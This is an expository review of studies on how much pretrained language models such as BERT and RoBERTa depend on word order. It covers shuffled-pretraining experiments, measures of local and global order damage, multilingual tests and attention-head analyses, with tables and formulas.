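Ravishankar and colleagues also fine-tuned the same models on SuperGLUE, a harder successor to GLUE, and on WinoGrande, a large set of puzzles about whom a sentence refers to. Scores are accuracies, except for CB, ReCoRD and MultiRC, which use F1, a measure that penalises both misses and false alarms.

| Task | What the model has to decide | Normal | Chunks of 4 | Full shuffle | No positions |
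|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | the answer to a yes-or-no question about a passage | 77.6 | 73.5 | 72.4 | 66.0 |
| CB | whether a writer is committed to a clause being true | 88.2 | 87.9 | 79.7 | 63.5 |
| ReCoRD | which name fills a gap in a statement about a news story | 73.5 | 64.6 | 61.1 | 23.8 |
| WiC | whether a word has the same sense in two sentences | 67.4 | 62.4 | 63.0 | 55.4 |
| WSC | whom a pronoun refers to | 73.5 | 65.3 | 62.9 | 63.1 |
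| WinoGrande | which of two candidates a sentence refers to | 62.9 | 59.5 | 55.7 | 52.7 |
| COPA | which of two alternatives goes with a premise | 61.6 | 60.8 | 59.7 | 55.6 |
| MultiRC | which answers to a question about a text are right | 67.8 | 66.2 | 66.2 | 52.8 |

On the first six tasks, the full shuffle lowered scores by an average of 8.1 points, compared with 3.3 on GLUE plus PAWS (3.1 on GLUE alone). The average drop on COPA and MultiRC was only 1.75 points, but neither result is convincing evidence that the task doesn't need word order. The normal model was less than 12 points above guessing on COPA, so its score had little room to fall. On MultiRC, the share of questions with every answer marked correctly fell from 21.9% to 15.0%.

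A Winograd sentence shows why word order matters. Ravishankar and colleagues give the example "Sid explained his theory to Mark but he couldn't convince him." Here "he" is Sid, because the person who explains a theory is the one trying to convince. Swapping the two names makes "he" refer to Mark, although the sentence contains the same words. A bag-of-words model must give the same answer both times, so it gets exactly one of the two right. The names themselves don't help, since neither is more likely to belong to the person explaining a theory.

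All the models received these sentences in normal order in fine-tuning and testing. The shuffled model lacked practice at using a name's position relative to "explained" to work out who did the explaining, and the labelled examples didn't fully make up for that. On WinoGrande, its lead over guessing was less than half the normal model's. Small training sets can't fully explain the gap between the models, because ReCoRD has about 100,000 training examples and shows the largest gap. Both ReCoRD and WinoGrande were filtered to remove examples solvable from word associations, which probably explains much of the contrast with GLUE.

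*When classifying grammatical role, BERT doesn’t care about word order* (Papadimitriou, Futrell and Mahowald, 2022) reports a similar division between BERT's layers. The early layers represent a noun's grammatical role mostly by the word itself, but in later layers word order becomes crucial for nouns in unusual roles.

On GLUE and PAWS, keeping chunks of four together in pretraining closed about 60% of the gap between the full shuffle and normal text. On the six order-sensitive tasks it closed just under 40%, reducing the average drop in score from 8.1 to 5.0 points, and on ReCoRD and BoolQ it closed less than 30%. The remaining gap isn't all due to long-range order, because cutting a sentence into fours also breaks many short phrases. Still, these tasks seem to benefit from pretraining on longer ordered stretches in a way that most GLUE tasks do not.

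### Looking for grammar in the shuffled model

Both teams also tried to recover grammatical structure from the models' vectors. A dependency tree links each word to the word it depends on, such as an object to its verb. Sinha and colleagues used a small neural network as the probe and recovered 87.0% of the links in newspaper sentences from the normal model and 79.4% from the fully shuffled one. But they recovered 80.1% from the frequency-only model, which was pretrained without any real sentences, so the probe had presumably learned most of the parsing. Ravishankar and colleagues used a simpler probe and sorted the links by length. The shuffled model came closest to the normal one on links between adjacent words, as expected given the leaks.

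A 2026 study gives a much bleaker picture of the same shuffled model. Vigneaux, Kennedy and colleagues (2026), in *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance*, used a probe from Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, which can do little parsing of its own. It learns a single matrix B such that, for the vectors x_i and x_j of two words,

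‖B(x_i − x_j)‖² ≈ the number of links between words i and j in the tree

and then joins the words into the tree with the shortest total distance. The probe recovered 81.5% of links from BERT but at most 9.3% from the shuffled RoBERTa. In BERT, accuracy fell steeply as the linked words moved apart, while in the shuffled model distance made almost no difference. Fixed expressions such as "as well as" went from among the best-recovered relations to among the worst. Vigneaux and colleagues suggest that normal models learn such expressions by detecting short sequences of words, which would be a clear case of reliance on local word groups.

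The suggestion is plausible, but the 9.3% is suspiciously low. A random tree over n words contains any particular link with probability 2/n, or 10% for a 20-word sentence, so the probe did about as well as chance. Random trees would also produce the flat relationship with distance. Hewitt and Manning got 26.8% from word vectors with no context or position, and 48.9% by linking each word to the next. The shuffled model has word vectors and position embeddings at its input, yet Vigneaux and colleagues report scores between 8.4% and 9.3% at every layer, including the input. A fault in how they aligned the text or trained the probe seems at least as likely as the model having no grammatical information. Until someone repeats the measurement, the earlier probes are a better guide.

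### What "removing order" can mean

Shuffling units of text within a window preserves the order inside each unit and the order of the windows. Sinha and colleagues pretrained models on text with the words shuffled within each sentence but the sentences kept in order, so the models could still learn how one sentence's topic leads to the next. Their results are therefore evidence about word order within sentences and provide little evidence about order across a long document.

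The same limits apply when a researcher shuffles only the test text. Whole words stay intact and some pairs survive in short sentences, so a claim that a classifier works "without word order" should include the unit shuffled, the shuffling window and the share of neighbouring pairs that survived. Sentence length is a subtler problem, mainly in training, because a model needs many texts to learn which words go with which lengths. Among the pretrained models here, only the one without position embeddings had no access to order in its input, and it is hard to compare with the others because it also had no information about which words shared a sentence.

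Some recent work treats order as a quantity to adjust. *Vocabulary shapes cross-lingual variation of word-order learnability in language models* (2026) shuffles whole words deliberately, to keep word forms intact, and draws each reordering π with a probability that depends on its distance d from the original:

P(π) ∝ exp(−θ · d(π, original))

A very large θ leaves the sentence unchanged, θ = 0 makes every order equally likely, and negative values favour the reverse order. At θ = 1, "the robot paints the cat" might become "robot the paints cat the", in which no word has moved more than one place.

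## Measuring damage to local and global order separately

A full shuffle separates neighbouring words and moves them far from where they started, so either change could explain a drop in accuracy. Chunk shuffles can preserve local order while disrupting global order, because larger chunks keep more neighbours together but still move across the whole text. The missing test does the reverse, disturbing neighbours while leaving words roughly in place.

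Clouâtre, Parthasarathi and colleagues (2022), in *Local Structure Matters Most*, tested both directions. They also scored local and global damage separately, so they could compare changes as different as shuffling a sentence and misspelling its words.

### Two measures

Both measures work on characters, which puts changes to words, word pieces and letters on one scale. For global order, Clouâtre and colleagues use the index displacement count, or IDC. If a text has k characters, and character j moves from position p(j) to position p′(j), then

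IDC = (1/k²) Σ_j |p′(j) − p(j)|

The IDC is the average distance a character moves, as a share of the text's length. An IDC of 0.3 means characters moved an average of 30% of the text's length. The maximum is 0.5.

The study measures local order with chrF-2, a machine translation metric that here gives the overlap in adjacent character pairs between the original and altered texts. An earlier draft, *Demystifying Neural Language Models' Insensitivity to Word-Order* (2021), instead counted the characters that lose their right-hand neighbour.

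An eight-letter string shows how independently the two kinds of damage can vary.

| Change | Result | IDC | Adjacent pairs kept, of 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halves swapped | efghabcd | 0.5 | 6 |
| Each neighbouring pair flipped | badcfehg | 0.125 | 0 |
| Whole string reversed | hgfedcba | 0.5 | 0 |

Swapping the halves of "abcdefgh" moves every letter four places, so the IDC is 8 × 4 / 64 = 0.5, but it breaks only one of the seven neighbouring pairs, "de". Flipping "ab", "cd", "ef" and "gh" moves every letter one place, so the IDC is only 8 × 1 / 64 = 0.125, but it breaks all seven pairs.

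The IDC of an ordinary chunk shuffle is easy to work out. With m equal chunks in random order, its average is

(m² − 1) / 3m²

which comes to 0.25 for two chunks, 0.31 for four and 0.33 for ten or more. Once a text has more than a few chunks, their size makes almost no difference to the IDC. So when accuracy recovers as the chunks grow, as it did for Pham and colleagues, global displacement has hardly changed, and the recovery has to come from order inside the chunks.

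### Fifty versions of each task

Clouâtre and colleagues altered the text using full shuffles, phrase shuffles and neighbour flips. A phrase shuffle is a chunk shuffle with chunks of varying length. It cuts the text after each unit with a fixed probability ρ, so the chunks average 1/ρ units (five units when ρ is 0.2). A neighbour flip goes through the text from left to right and, with a fixed probability, swaps a unit with the one after it. Neighbour flips make the missing test possible because they can break nearly any number of adjacent pairs without moving anything very far.

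They applied each operation to words, word pieces and single characters. The draft gives these examples for the sentence "The scholar is typesetting."

| Alteration | Result | IDC | Characters that lose their right-hand neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full shuffle of words | scholar typesetting is The. | 0.29 | 19% |
| Phrase shuffle of word pieces | is typeThe schosetting lar. | 0.35 | 19% |
| Neighbour flip of characters | heT cshlori sa typeesttnig. | 0.04 | 71% |

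Varying the probabilities produced 11 alterations of words, 11 of word pieces and 27 of characters. Including the normal text, there were 50 versions of each of eight GLUE tasks. These were the seven tasks in the earlier table and one that involves rating how similar two sentences are.

The models included RoBERTa and BART, another pretrained transformer. To see whether the results depended on pretraining or on the transformer design, Clouâtre and colleagues added a transformer with RoBERTa's architecture but no pretraining, a convolutional network and a recurrent network. All had between 100 and 130 million parameters, and the scores are averages over five runs.

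It isn't entirely clear whether the models were trained on altered text. The draft describes training and testing every model on it, but an appendix seems to describe altering the text only after training. If the appendix is right, part of each drop comes from unfamiliar input, as in any experiment that alters text only at test time.

### What predicted the loss

Clouâtre and colleagues compared the two measures using rank correlation, which measures how closely the order of the 50 versions by damage matches their order by score. For the pretrained models, the convolutional network and the recurrent network, the correlation with GLUE scores was strong for chrF-2 and weak for IDC.

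The weak correlation for IDC is less informative than it looks. By the formula above, nearly every full or phrase shuffle has an IDC of about a third, while most neighbour flips have one close to zero. The versions therefore fall into two groups, with little difference in IDC within each. Both groups include everything from shuffled words to mangled spelling, so scores vary a great deal within each group, and IDC had little chance of predicting them well.

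Fully shuffling the word pieces of a text hurt performance about as much as flipping characters with their neighbours 10% of the time. The shuffle moves the average character by about a third of the text, while the flips hardly move anything. But the two have roughly the same chrF-2, because they break a similar share of adjacent character pairs. A single flip breaks three pairs (turning "abcd" into "acbd" breaks "ab", "bc" and "cd"), so flipping one character in ten breaks about a quarter of all pairs. Shuffling word pieces breaks the pairs where pieces meet, which is also about a quarter if a piece averages four characters.

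Misspelling a word also breaks it into unfamiliar pieces, and this, rather than the change in order, could explain the result. A pretrained model has a vector for "typesetting", or for its two halves, but it has to read "typeesttnig" as unrelated fragments. Clouâtre and colleagues tested this explanation with models that read characters, including the pretrained model CharBERT. The correlations stayed about the same, so they concluded that the loss of familiar word pieces is not the main cause. However, a character-level model still has to recognise words by their spelling, so flipped letters can make words unrecognisable to it too.

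### Letters in words and words in phrases

In this study, "local order" mostly means the order of letters within a word, whereas in the news experiment it meant the order of word pieces in phrases about four pieces long. This difference affects how to interpret the main finding. Fully shuffling the words destroys nearly all the local order of word pieces but only mildly changes the local order of letters, because most adjacent pairs of letters are inside words and stay together.

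chrF-2 hardly registers changes to phrases. "Not bad but dull" and "bad but not dull" give opposite verdicts on how boring a film is, but ignoring capitals, the second keeps all but one of the first's adjacent character pairs. If a classifier depended heavily on phrases like "not dull", reordering the words could ruin its answers while chrF-2 stayed close to 1. The strong correlation across all 50 versions would probably survive this, because more than half of the versions alter characters and the most severe of those reduce the text to nonsense.

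In the draft, Clouâtre and colleagues also measured 16 word reorderings used in earlier research, such as swapping nouns and rearranging the branches of a sentence's grammatical tree. Most changed global order considerably and left local order largely intact. The researchers argue that earlier studies found models so insensitive to reordering because it mainly disturbed global order, which the models barely needed. The data are consistent with this explanation, but also with a simpler one, that a model needs to recognise the words and can often do without their arrangement.

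Clouâtre and colleagues offer a similar explanation, suggesting that much of GLUE could be solved from a bag of words, with local structure needed mainly to build words out of letters. If so, their results are stronger evidence that models rely on single words than that they rely on word groups. But their suggestion is about GLUE as a whole, and Hessel and Schofield's scores for shuffled BERT show that it holds far better for MNLI than for RTE.

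The transformer without pretraining behaved like a bag of words. Changing the order of words or word pieces did not affect its score, but changing spelling did. Setting its position embeddings to zero in both training and testing changed the score by about 2% in either direction, whereas the pretrained model did much worse without them. Clouâtre and colleagues think a single task has too few labelled examples for a model to learn what the positions mean. That fits the evidence from the previous section that much of a classifier's use of word order comes from pretraining. But the model without pretraining also did no better than chance on RTE and very poorly on MRPC and CoLA, so shuffling could not have lowered its accuracy much on those tasks.

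### The same misspelling every time

Random flips can give the same word different spellings in different sentences, but Sperduti and Moreo (2025), in *Typoglycemia under the Hood*, scrambled each word the same way every time. In one version of English Wikipedia, they kept each word's first and last letters and sorted the rest alphabetically, so "embedding" always became "ebddeimng". In another, they sorted all the letters. They left words of fewer than four letters unchanged in both versions. They then pretrained a small BERT from scratch on each version and on normal text, and fine-tuned all three models on GLUE.

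The table gives accuracies for the first three tasks and the correlation, multiplied by 100, for CoLA. The third column is for a model with four times as much pretraining as the others.

| Task | Normal | Inner letters sorted | Inner letters sorted, longer pretraining | All letters sorted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 77.1 | 70.7 | 77.0 | 75.4 |
| QNLI | 85.5 | 81.7 | 84.8 | 83.5 |
| SST-2 | 84.7 | 78.5 | 84.2 | 85.8 |
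| CoLA | 19.5 | 10.6 | 13.8 | 7.2 |
| Average of eight tasks | 71.2 | 67.5 | 70.9 | 69.4 |

By chrF-2, this is severe local damage, yet the average fell by only two to four points. This is probably because a consistent scramble, like Wu and colleagues' cipher, preserves the identity of words. To a BERT-style model, "peorsn" is a new token that appears wherever "person" used to. Random flips therefore probably do their harm by making words unrecognisable, since letter order matters to the model only for telling words apart.

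Sorting the letters within words makes some words identical, such as "form" and "from". Sperduti and Moreo checked the British National Corpus, a large collection of English texts, and found that this affects 0.12% of distinct words when the first and last letters stay in place and 1.3% when they are sorted too. These shares slightly understate the problem, because the 1.3% includes very common words like "with" and "there". But context is usually enough to recover the original word. When they removed such a word from an intact sentence and had an ordinary BERT choose among the candidates, it preferred the right one about 97% of the time, though many of these choices are easy, like "with" against "whit".

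More pretraining brought the model with sorted inner letters almost level with the normal model, though the normal model didn't get the extra steps. It didn't help the model with fully sorted letters, and Sperduti and Moreo conclude that also sorting the end letters permanently loses information. I consider that difference tentative because the fully sorted model was ahead after equal training, despite having less information. This suggests that chance variation between runs is large.

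### Other languages

In *Local Structure Matters Most in Most Languages* (2022), Clouâtre, Parthasarathi and colleagues repeated their study on eight multilingual tasks. They fine-tuned three pretrained models on normal English and tested them on text in other languages, with word pieces and characters altered in 43 ways. They left out changes to whole words because not every language marks word boundaries with spaces. One of the models, Canine, reads characters directly instead of word pieces.

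The pattern held broadly, with scores falling as local damage increased and showing a much weaker relation to global displacement. The claim covers more than 120 languages, but most appear in only one task, finding a sentence's translation by comparing vectors. That task is not classification and involved no fine-tuning. The other seven tasks cover three to fifteen languages each.

Two exceptions stand out. On PAWS-X, a multilingual version of PAWS, scores fell sharply when pieces moved around, even if local order stayed mostly intact. For text in Chinese characters, the link between local damage and scores was weaker. Clouâtre and colleagues point out that Chinese writes "water" as one character, which no shuffle can break, whereas shuffling can turn the English word into "rtawe". This supports the reading that the local damage in the study is mainly damage to words.

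Languages also differ in how much they rely on word order. Russian marks subjects and objects with endings, so a reader can often tell who did what to whom from a shuffled sentence. Feldman and colleagues, whose missing-word test appeared earlier, checked whether multilingual models use such endings to make up for lost word order. They shuffled content words, swapped words with their grammatical dependents (such as a verb with its object), and, in a separate test, replaced every word with its dictionary form. The table gives the percentage of hidden words that multilingual BERT recovered.

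| Language | Normal | Dictionary forms | Content words shuffled | Linked words swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 21.9 | 16.7 | 12.3 | 6.0 |
| German | 14.3 | 6.0 | 7.5 | 7.8 |
| Spanish | 25.1 | 14.3 | 14.3 | 6.3 |
| Russian | 27.6 | 11.9 | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| Chinese | 44.3 | 44.8 | 22.3 | 13.3 |

Removing word endings lowered performance most in German and Russian and made no real difference in Chinese, which has almost none. So the model uses endings where they exist. But endings did not prevent a large loss when the words were fully shuffled. The model lost 97% of its accuracy in Russian and 93% in English.

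The swaps did more harm than shuffling the content words in every language except German. But in English the swaps moved 46% of the words and the shuffle moved 16%, so the larger drop doesn't show that grammatical links matter more than other kinds of order. Feldman and colleagues add that these models weren't fine-tuned and may behave differently from classifiers that were.

### Order in the distant context of a language model

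One would expect word order to matter least in text far from the point where a model makes its prediction. O'Connor and Andreas (2021), in *What Context Features Can Transformer Language Models Use?*, tested this for models that predict the next word. They trained models with the GPT-2 architecture on Wikipedia articles, altered a stretch of 512 tokens, and left the text after it intact. Then they measured how well the models predicted words in the intact text.

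Their measure is usable information, the amount by which a context improves the predictions of a model trained to use it. This can be much less than the information the context contains in principle. Suppose a text contains a scrambled code computed from a password, followed by the password. The code narrows down the password almost completely, but no practical model can reverse the computation, so the code provides no usable information.

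To find how much usable information an alteration removes, O'Connor and Andreas trained separate models with the distant text intact, altered and absent. If L is a model's average prediction error (the negative logarithm of the probability it gives the correct word), the share removed is

(L_altered − L_intact) / (L_absent − L_intact)

A value of 0 means the alteration did no harm, and 1 means it did as much harm as removing the distant text. Each model trains on the same kind of text it is tested on, so unfamiliar input can't explain the losses. "Mid-range" in the table refers to predictions in the first 256 tokens after the altered text, and "long-range" to predictions in the next 256.

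| Change to the distant text | Removed, mid-range | Removed, long-range |
|---|---|---|
| All words shuffled | 41% | 84% |
| Groups of three words shuffled | 31% | 50% |
| Groups of three shuffled within each sentence | 16% | 35% |
| Words shuffled within each group of three | 14% | 41% |
| Sentences shuffled | 17% | 14% |
| Replaced by earlier text from the same article | 55% | 69% |

Even at long range, a bag of words retained only 16% of the usable information. Keeping groups of three words together raised that to 50%, so short word groups matter a good deal, but keeping the groups in their own sentences added another 15 points. The order of the sentences mattered much less. A distant passage's contribution seems to depend mostly on which words occur together in a sentence and roughly how they are arranged there.

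These are shares of a small total, since extending the context from 256 to 768 tokens lowered perplexity by only about 4%. The paper's abstract puts the loss from shuffling words within sentences below 15% at both ranges, but its results section gives 55% at long range. O'Connor and Andreas caution that their results apply to language models and that the same analysis might give very different results on another task. Shuffled BERT's scores on GLUE suggest that the results would often be very different.

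O'Connor and Andreas also applied the alterations only at test time, to a model trained on normal text. Some shuffles of three-word groups did about as little damage as before. Models trained on distant text with only its nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs had made slightly better long-range predictions than models given the full text, probably because they overfitted less. But deleting the other words only at test time made predictions much worse, even though those words had contributed almost no usable information.

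## What keeps predictions stable when words are shuffled

Three main explanations have been offered for classifiers often giving the same answer to shuffled text. A classifier may rely on a few telling words, such as "thrilling" in a film review. In tasks with two texts, it may rely on words that the two texts share. It may also roughly reconstruct the original word order.

These explanations have different implications for whether a classifier uses local or global evidence. A single word that indicates the class is the most local kind of evidence. Matching a word in a question with a word in an answer connects distant parts of the input but doesn't require word order. A classifier that infers the original order may rely on order in normal text even though it scores well on shuffled text.

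### Telling words in film reviews

Pham and colleagues used LIME, a method for explaining a classifier's individual decisions, to find the words that influenced each prediction. LIME masks random sets of words in a text and records how the classifier's confidence in its label changes. It then gives each word a score between −1 and 1, which is roughly the average drop in confidence when that word is masked.

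They first checked whether shuffling changes these scores. For each of six tasks, they took 100 examples that RoBERTa had labelled correctly in five different shuffles. The average size of a word's score fell by 0.036 on CoLA and 0.019 on RTE but changed by only about 0.008 on the other four tasks. They conclude that on those four tasks a word contributes almost the same amount whatever surrounds it. That may be right, but they had selected examples whose labels stayed correct after shuffling, which makes stable scores less surprising. The average can also stay the same while the scores of individual words change, for example if the score for "not" shrank and the score for "good" grew by the same amount.

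The SST-2 analysis covered all 523 film-review sentences that RoBERTa labelled correctly in five out of five shuffles, about 65% of the balanced test set. The highest-scoring word in each sentence was checked against a list of 2,006 positive and 4,783 negative words. Only 300 of the 523 top words (57%) were on the list. All 174 positive words came from positive reviews, and 119 of the 126 negative words (94.4%) came from negative ones. ALBERT gave nearly the same result.

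With a larger dictionary, which covered 79% of the top words, the figure for positive words fell from 100% to 86%, while that for negative words stayed at about 94%. The 100% was therefore partly due to the smaller dictionary, which contains mostly clear cases.

Pham and colleagues estimate that a single word is enough to predict at least 60% of SST-2 labels. In the direct count, the word list gave the right label for only 293 of the 872 validation sentences, about a third. The 60% estimate assumes that the 223 top words missing from the list are just as informative as the ones on it.

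The test is also partly circular, because the top word is the one that most supports the label RoBERTa has already chosen. In a review containing both "dull" and "thrilling", the top word will probably be "thrilling" if RoBERTa labelled the review positive and "dull" if it labelled it negative. RoBERTa had labelled all the selected sentences correctly, so a top word with a clear sentiment was likely to agree with the true label. The result shows that a suitable word was present and affected the decision. It doesn't show that a classifier could do the task from one word alone, because it would first need a way to choose that word.

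LIME scores also can't show whether a classifier relies on single words or on combinations. Suppose a classifier flags an article only when "senator" and "traitor" both appear. Masking either word lowers the classifier's confidence, so both words get high scores, just as two independent keywords would.

Keywords are still the most convincing explanation for much of the stability on SST-2. In Hessel and Schofield's comparison, a simple average of word vectors came within seven points of shuffled BERT on this task.

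### Words that two texts share

Whether a sentence answers a question depends on both texts, so a keyword in one of them is seldom enough to decide. Words that the two texts share can help a lot, though. One GLUE task asks for a rating, from 0 to 5, of how similar two sentences are. When Pham and colleagues shuffled one sentence of each pair, the rank correlation between the models' ratings and the human ones, multiplied by 100, fell only from 89.7 to 87.8. Sentences made of the same words usually have similar meanings, so a model that matched words would lose little accuracy.

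To test whether RoBERTa matches words, the researchers examined its attention on QNLI, the task of deciding whether a sentence contains the answer to a question. The model has 144 attention heads, 12 in each of its 12 layers. They took the 1,776 positive examples whose label stayed the same through five shuffles and shuffled the question in each. For every head, they listed the three strongest attention weights linking a question word to an answer word. They then picked the head whose three word pairs were closest in spelling, measured by the number of single-letter changes needed to turn one word into the other (one for "manage" and "managed").

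In 1,590 examples, the best head's three word pairs differed by at most four changes in total. In 1,453 of those examples, the same head still matched similar words when the question was in its normal order. Only 15 heads accounted for all 1,453 examples, and heads in the first three layers accounted for 92% of those examples.

Three of the 144 heads did 87% of the matching. Some matches are likely to be luck, because the best head was picked for each example, but luck would have spread the matches over many more heads. The same three heads did between 76% and 89% of the matching in classifiers for QQP, RTE and MRPC, although each was fine-tuned separately, so the matching probably comes from pretraining. *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains* found similar evidence in a newer generative model, which extracted answers from word-shuffled reasoning 78.3% of the time with pretraining alone, nearly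 the same rate as after instruction training.

Pham and colleagues then switched off the 15 matching heads and tested RoBERTa on questions in normal order. It had classified all these examples correctly with every head working. As a control, they switched off 15 random heads.

| QNLI examples | Accuracy, 15 random heads off | Accuracy, 15 matching heads off |
|---|---|---|
| 1,453 positive examples with matched words | 99.3% | 90.4% |
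| 1,453 random positive examples | 99.2% | 91.1% |
| 1,453 random positive and 1,453 random negative examples | 98.2% | 77.9% |
| All 5,000 examples | 97.0% | 75.5% |

Without the matching heads, RoBERTa lost about half of its lead over random guessing, which would score 50% on the full set. Most of the new errors were on negative examples, where it accepted sentences that don't answer the question. If it was as accurate on the positive examples in the mixed set as on those in the row above, its accuracy on the negative ones fell to about 65%.

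This is odd if RoBERTa treats shared words as a sign that the answer is there, because removing the matches should then produce more rejections. One possible explanation is that the negative pairs share words too. Pham and colleagues found similar matches among them, and GLUE was designed to exclude pairs with little overlap. A question word with no counterpart in the other text may show that a pair is negative, and a model that can't compare the texts would miss that.

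Another possibility is that switching off these heads damages the network in general and pushes it towards "yes". The control doesn't rule this out. The matching heads are mostly in the first three layers, where any damage affects every later layer, but Pham and colleagues don't describe restricting the random heads to particular layers. Random heads from the same layers would make a fairer comparison. The experiment is good evidence that the 15 heads matter for QNLI, but weaker evidence about what RoBERTa does with the matches.

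Word matching draws on the whole input regardless of word order, since attention heads connect a question word to an answer word wherever the two appear. A small drop in accuracy after shuffling on a task like QNLI is therefore poor evidence that the classifier relies on local word groups.

Matching should help less on examples designed to defeat shortcuts, such as those in ANLI, an inference dataset that people wrote to fool models. After a full shuffle of one sentence, RoBERTa kept only 57.7% of its correct ANLI answers. Its sensitivity score was 0.63 on ANLI and 0.38 on RTE, where a score of 1 means guessing.

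### Order that the words give away

A classifier's predictions might also stay the same after shuffling because the original order can sometimes be inferred from the words alone. In Chen and colleagues' example "Sam throws the rock", only Sam can be the one throwing, but shuffling "Sam beats John" leaves it unclear who beats whom.

Their measure of this redundancy, for a sentence s and its shuffled words t, is easier to interpret as a difference:

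pmi(s; t) = log₂ q(s | t) − log₂ p(s)

The first term measures how recoverable the order is. It is 0 when the unscrambling model assigns all its probability to the original sentence and −1 when it splits that probability equally between the original and one other order. The second term measures how improbable the original sentence is, and adds about 30 for a sentence with a probability of one in a billion. Uncertainty over who beat whom therefore lowers the value by only 1, while one unusual word can raise it by several.

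A high value may therefore reflect rare words as much as recoverable order. Chen and colleagues controlled for sentence length, which only partly removes this problem. Rare, distinctive words might also keep a label stable on their own, so the keyword explanation could predict the same correlation between high values and stable answers.

The estimates are also noisy. Averaged over sentences, the measure gives a lower bound on the true information that shuffled words carry about the original, and the bound is loose when the unscrambling model is poor. With exact probabilities, no sentence could have a negative value, since learning which words it contains only rules out alternatives. Yet many sentences had negative values, so at least one of the two probability estimates was off for each of them. Chen and colleagues interpret these as cases where the model gives another order a higher probability.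 For "consumers who said jobs are difficult to find jumped to 32", it produced "32 consumers who are said to be difficult to find jobs jumped".

Some of that error probably comes from the training data, which consisted of 100,000 Wikipedia sentences, each shuffled six ways. The unscrambling model tended to turn questions into statements, such as "why were the Viking raids so successful?" into "the Viking raids were successful why so?" This tendency is a handicap on QQP, which consists entirely of questions.

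The link between this measure and stable predictions was positive but uncertain. Noise in a measure usually weakens its apparent effect, so the real link could be stronger, but rare words may have inflated the observed one. Chen and colleagues used only examples that RoBERTa classified correctly before shuffling.

Differences between tasks are more useful for choosing between explanations. For SST-2, stability hardly depended on the measure, which is consistent with classifiers relying on keywords. The same was true for MRPC, where the result is consistent with classifiers matching words between the two sentences. For BoolQ and COPA, stability depended strongly on the measure, so recoverable word order is a more plausible explanation for those tasks.

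### How well models put scrambled text back in order

In *How Order-Sensitive Are LLMs?*, Kang, He and colleagues (2026) directly tested whether generative language models can restore scrambled text to its original order. They used 3,543 fixed four-character expressions from Chinese, Japanese and Korean because each has only one accepted order, while the words of a scrambled sentence can often be arranged in several acceptable ways. They gave twelve models all 23 possible scrambles of each expression and asked for the original expression and its meaning.

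The models, which included GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, restored 21% of the scrambles on average without worked examples or step-by-step instructions. None exceeded 32%. Stronger models are now available. People given a sample of the same scrambles restored between 46.5% in Korean and 88.6% in simplified Chinese.

The table shows the models' success rate by how many of the three neighbouring word pairs the scramble kept. It separates expressions that a model explained well in their normal order from those it explained badly.

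| Neighbouring pairs kept | Restored, if explained well | Restored, if explained badly |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18.4% | 4.8% |
| 1 | 28.8% | 7.6% |
| 2 | 40.2% | 13.1% |

Keeping two pairs instead of none more than doubled the success rate in both groups. This makes chunk shuffles harder to interpret, because larger chunks preserve more local order but also make the original global order easier to infer. If accuracy rises with chunk size, the classifier may be relying on short word groups, or it may be using them to infer the order of the whole sentence.

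Reconstructing a fixed expression is still a very different task from classifying a sentence, and it depends heavily on memory. In a small trial, two of the models restored 30.6% of common expressions and 10.2% of rare ones. The form of the requested answer also matters. When Kang and colleagues asked for the expression without an explanation, the success rate on a sample of 200 scrambles was 43.5%.

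Models can also explain a scrambled expression correctly but fail to restore its order, a pattern that Kang and colleagues emphasise. Their scores suggest that scrambling still obscures some of the meaning. Explanations averaged about 0.83 out of 1 for accuracy when the expressions were intact and 0.46 when they were scrambled. On the scale given to human raters, 0.46 means a largely correct explanation with noticeable errors. That may often be enough for a classifier that only has to choose between two labels.

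### Shuffled words inside the network

A label can stay the same even when the calculation behind it changes a lot, so Hessel and Schofield compared the internal vectors of intact and shuffled text. They ran 800 GLUE sentences through pretrained BERT and RoBERTa, without fine-tuning, and shuffled each sentence 32 times.

They call their first measure token identifiability. At each layer, they paired every vector from the intact sentence with one from the shuffled sentence so that the total similarity was as high as possible. They then counted how often a word was paired with itself and divided this by the rate for random vectors. A value of 1 would mean shuffling had made the words unrecognisable. Identifiability fell in later layers but stayed at about 16 times the chance rate or higher.

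This is a lenient test, because a model that ignored context completely would pair every word with itself. Each layer of BERT also adds its result to the vector it receives, so a word's vector tends to keep much of the word's own identity. High identifiability is therefore compatible with all three explanations. *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* (2026) found that largely the same neurons were linked to a language whether or not the words were shuffled. This result calls for similar caution, because a model can usually recognise a language from its words alone.

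Hessel and Schofield's other measure, self-attention distance, measures how much shuffling a sentence changes each word's attention weights, once the weights are put back into the original word order. A distance of 0 means no change, and 1 means as much change as random reordering would cause. The distance grew in later layers but stayed well below 1, and it varied widely between heads. Some heads apparently link much the same words regardless of position, as RoBERTa's word-matching heads do, while others depend more on position.

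Alleman and colleagues examined what kinds of order affect pretrained BERT. They put the vectors of the altered sentence back in the original order and measured their distance from the vectors of the intact one:

distortion = ‖Z − P⁻¹Z̃‖ / √(Td)

Z holds the standardised vectors of the intact sentences, Z̃ holds those of the altered sentences, P is the reordering, T is the number of words and d is the length of each vector. The result is 0 if nothing changes and about 1.41 if the two sets of vectors are as different as random vectors.

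Shuffling small chunks distorted BERT's vectors from the early layers on, but shuffling larger chunks of up to seven words had little effect until the deeper layers. This suggests that BERT first combines nearby words and then draws on longer stretches of text. A classifier built on BERT can use both local and longer-range information, even if its task needs only one.

BERT also responded to grammar. When Alleman and colleagues swapped two complete phrases, the vectors changed less than when they swapped stretches of the same length that cut across phrases. This was true even for words that had not moved. Swapping neighbouring words also changed the vectors more when the swap crossed a phrase boundary, and the effect grew with the number of boundaries crossed. In "the old dog chased a cat", for example, swapping "old" and "dog" stays within a phrase, while swapping "dog" and "chased" crosses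 a boundary.

Words in the same phrase also tend to occur together, which could have produced this difference without any grammar. But the difference remained after Alleman and colleagues accounted for co-occurrence, and networks with random weights did not show it. Pretrained BERT is clearly not a bag-of-words model, so a fine-tuned classifier that ignores word order fails to use information available from pretraining.

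In *What Simple Readouts Miss in Continuous Language Diffusion*, Du and Ma (2026) shuffled texts at several chunk sizes and compared the average of each text's vectors before and after. For BERT, the similarity fell from 0.890 with chunks of eight words to 0.724 with a full shuffle, where 1 means the averages point in the same direction. For the encoder of T5, another pretrained transformer, it fell from 0.906 to 0.729.

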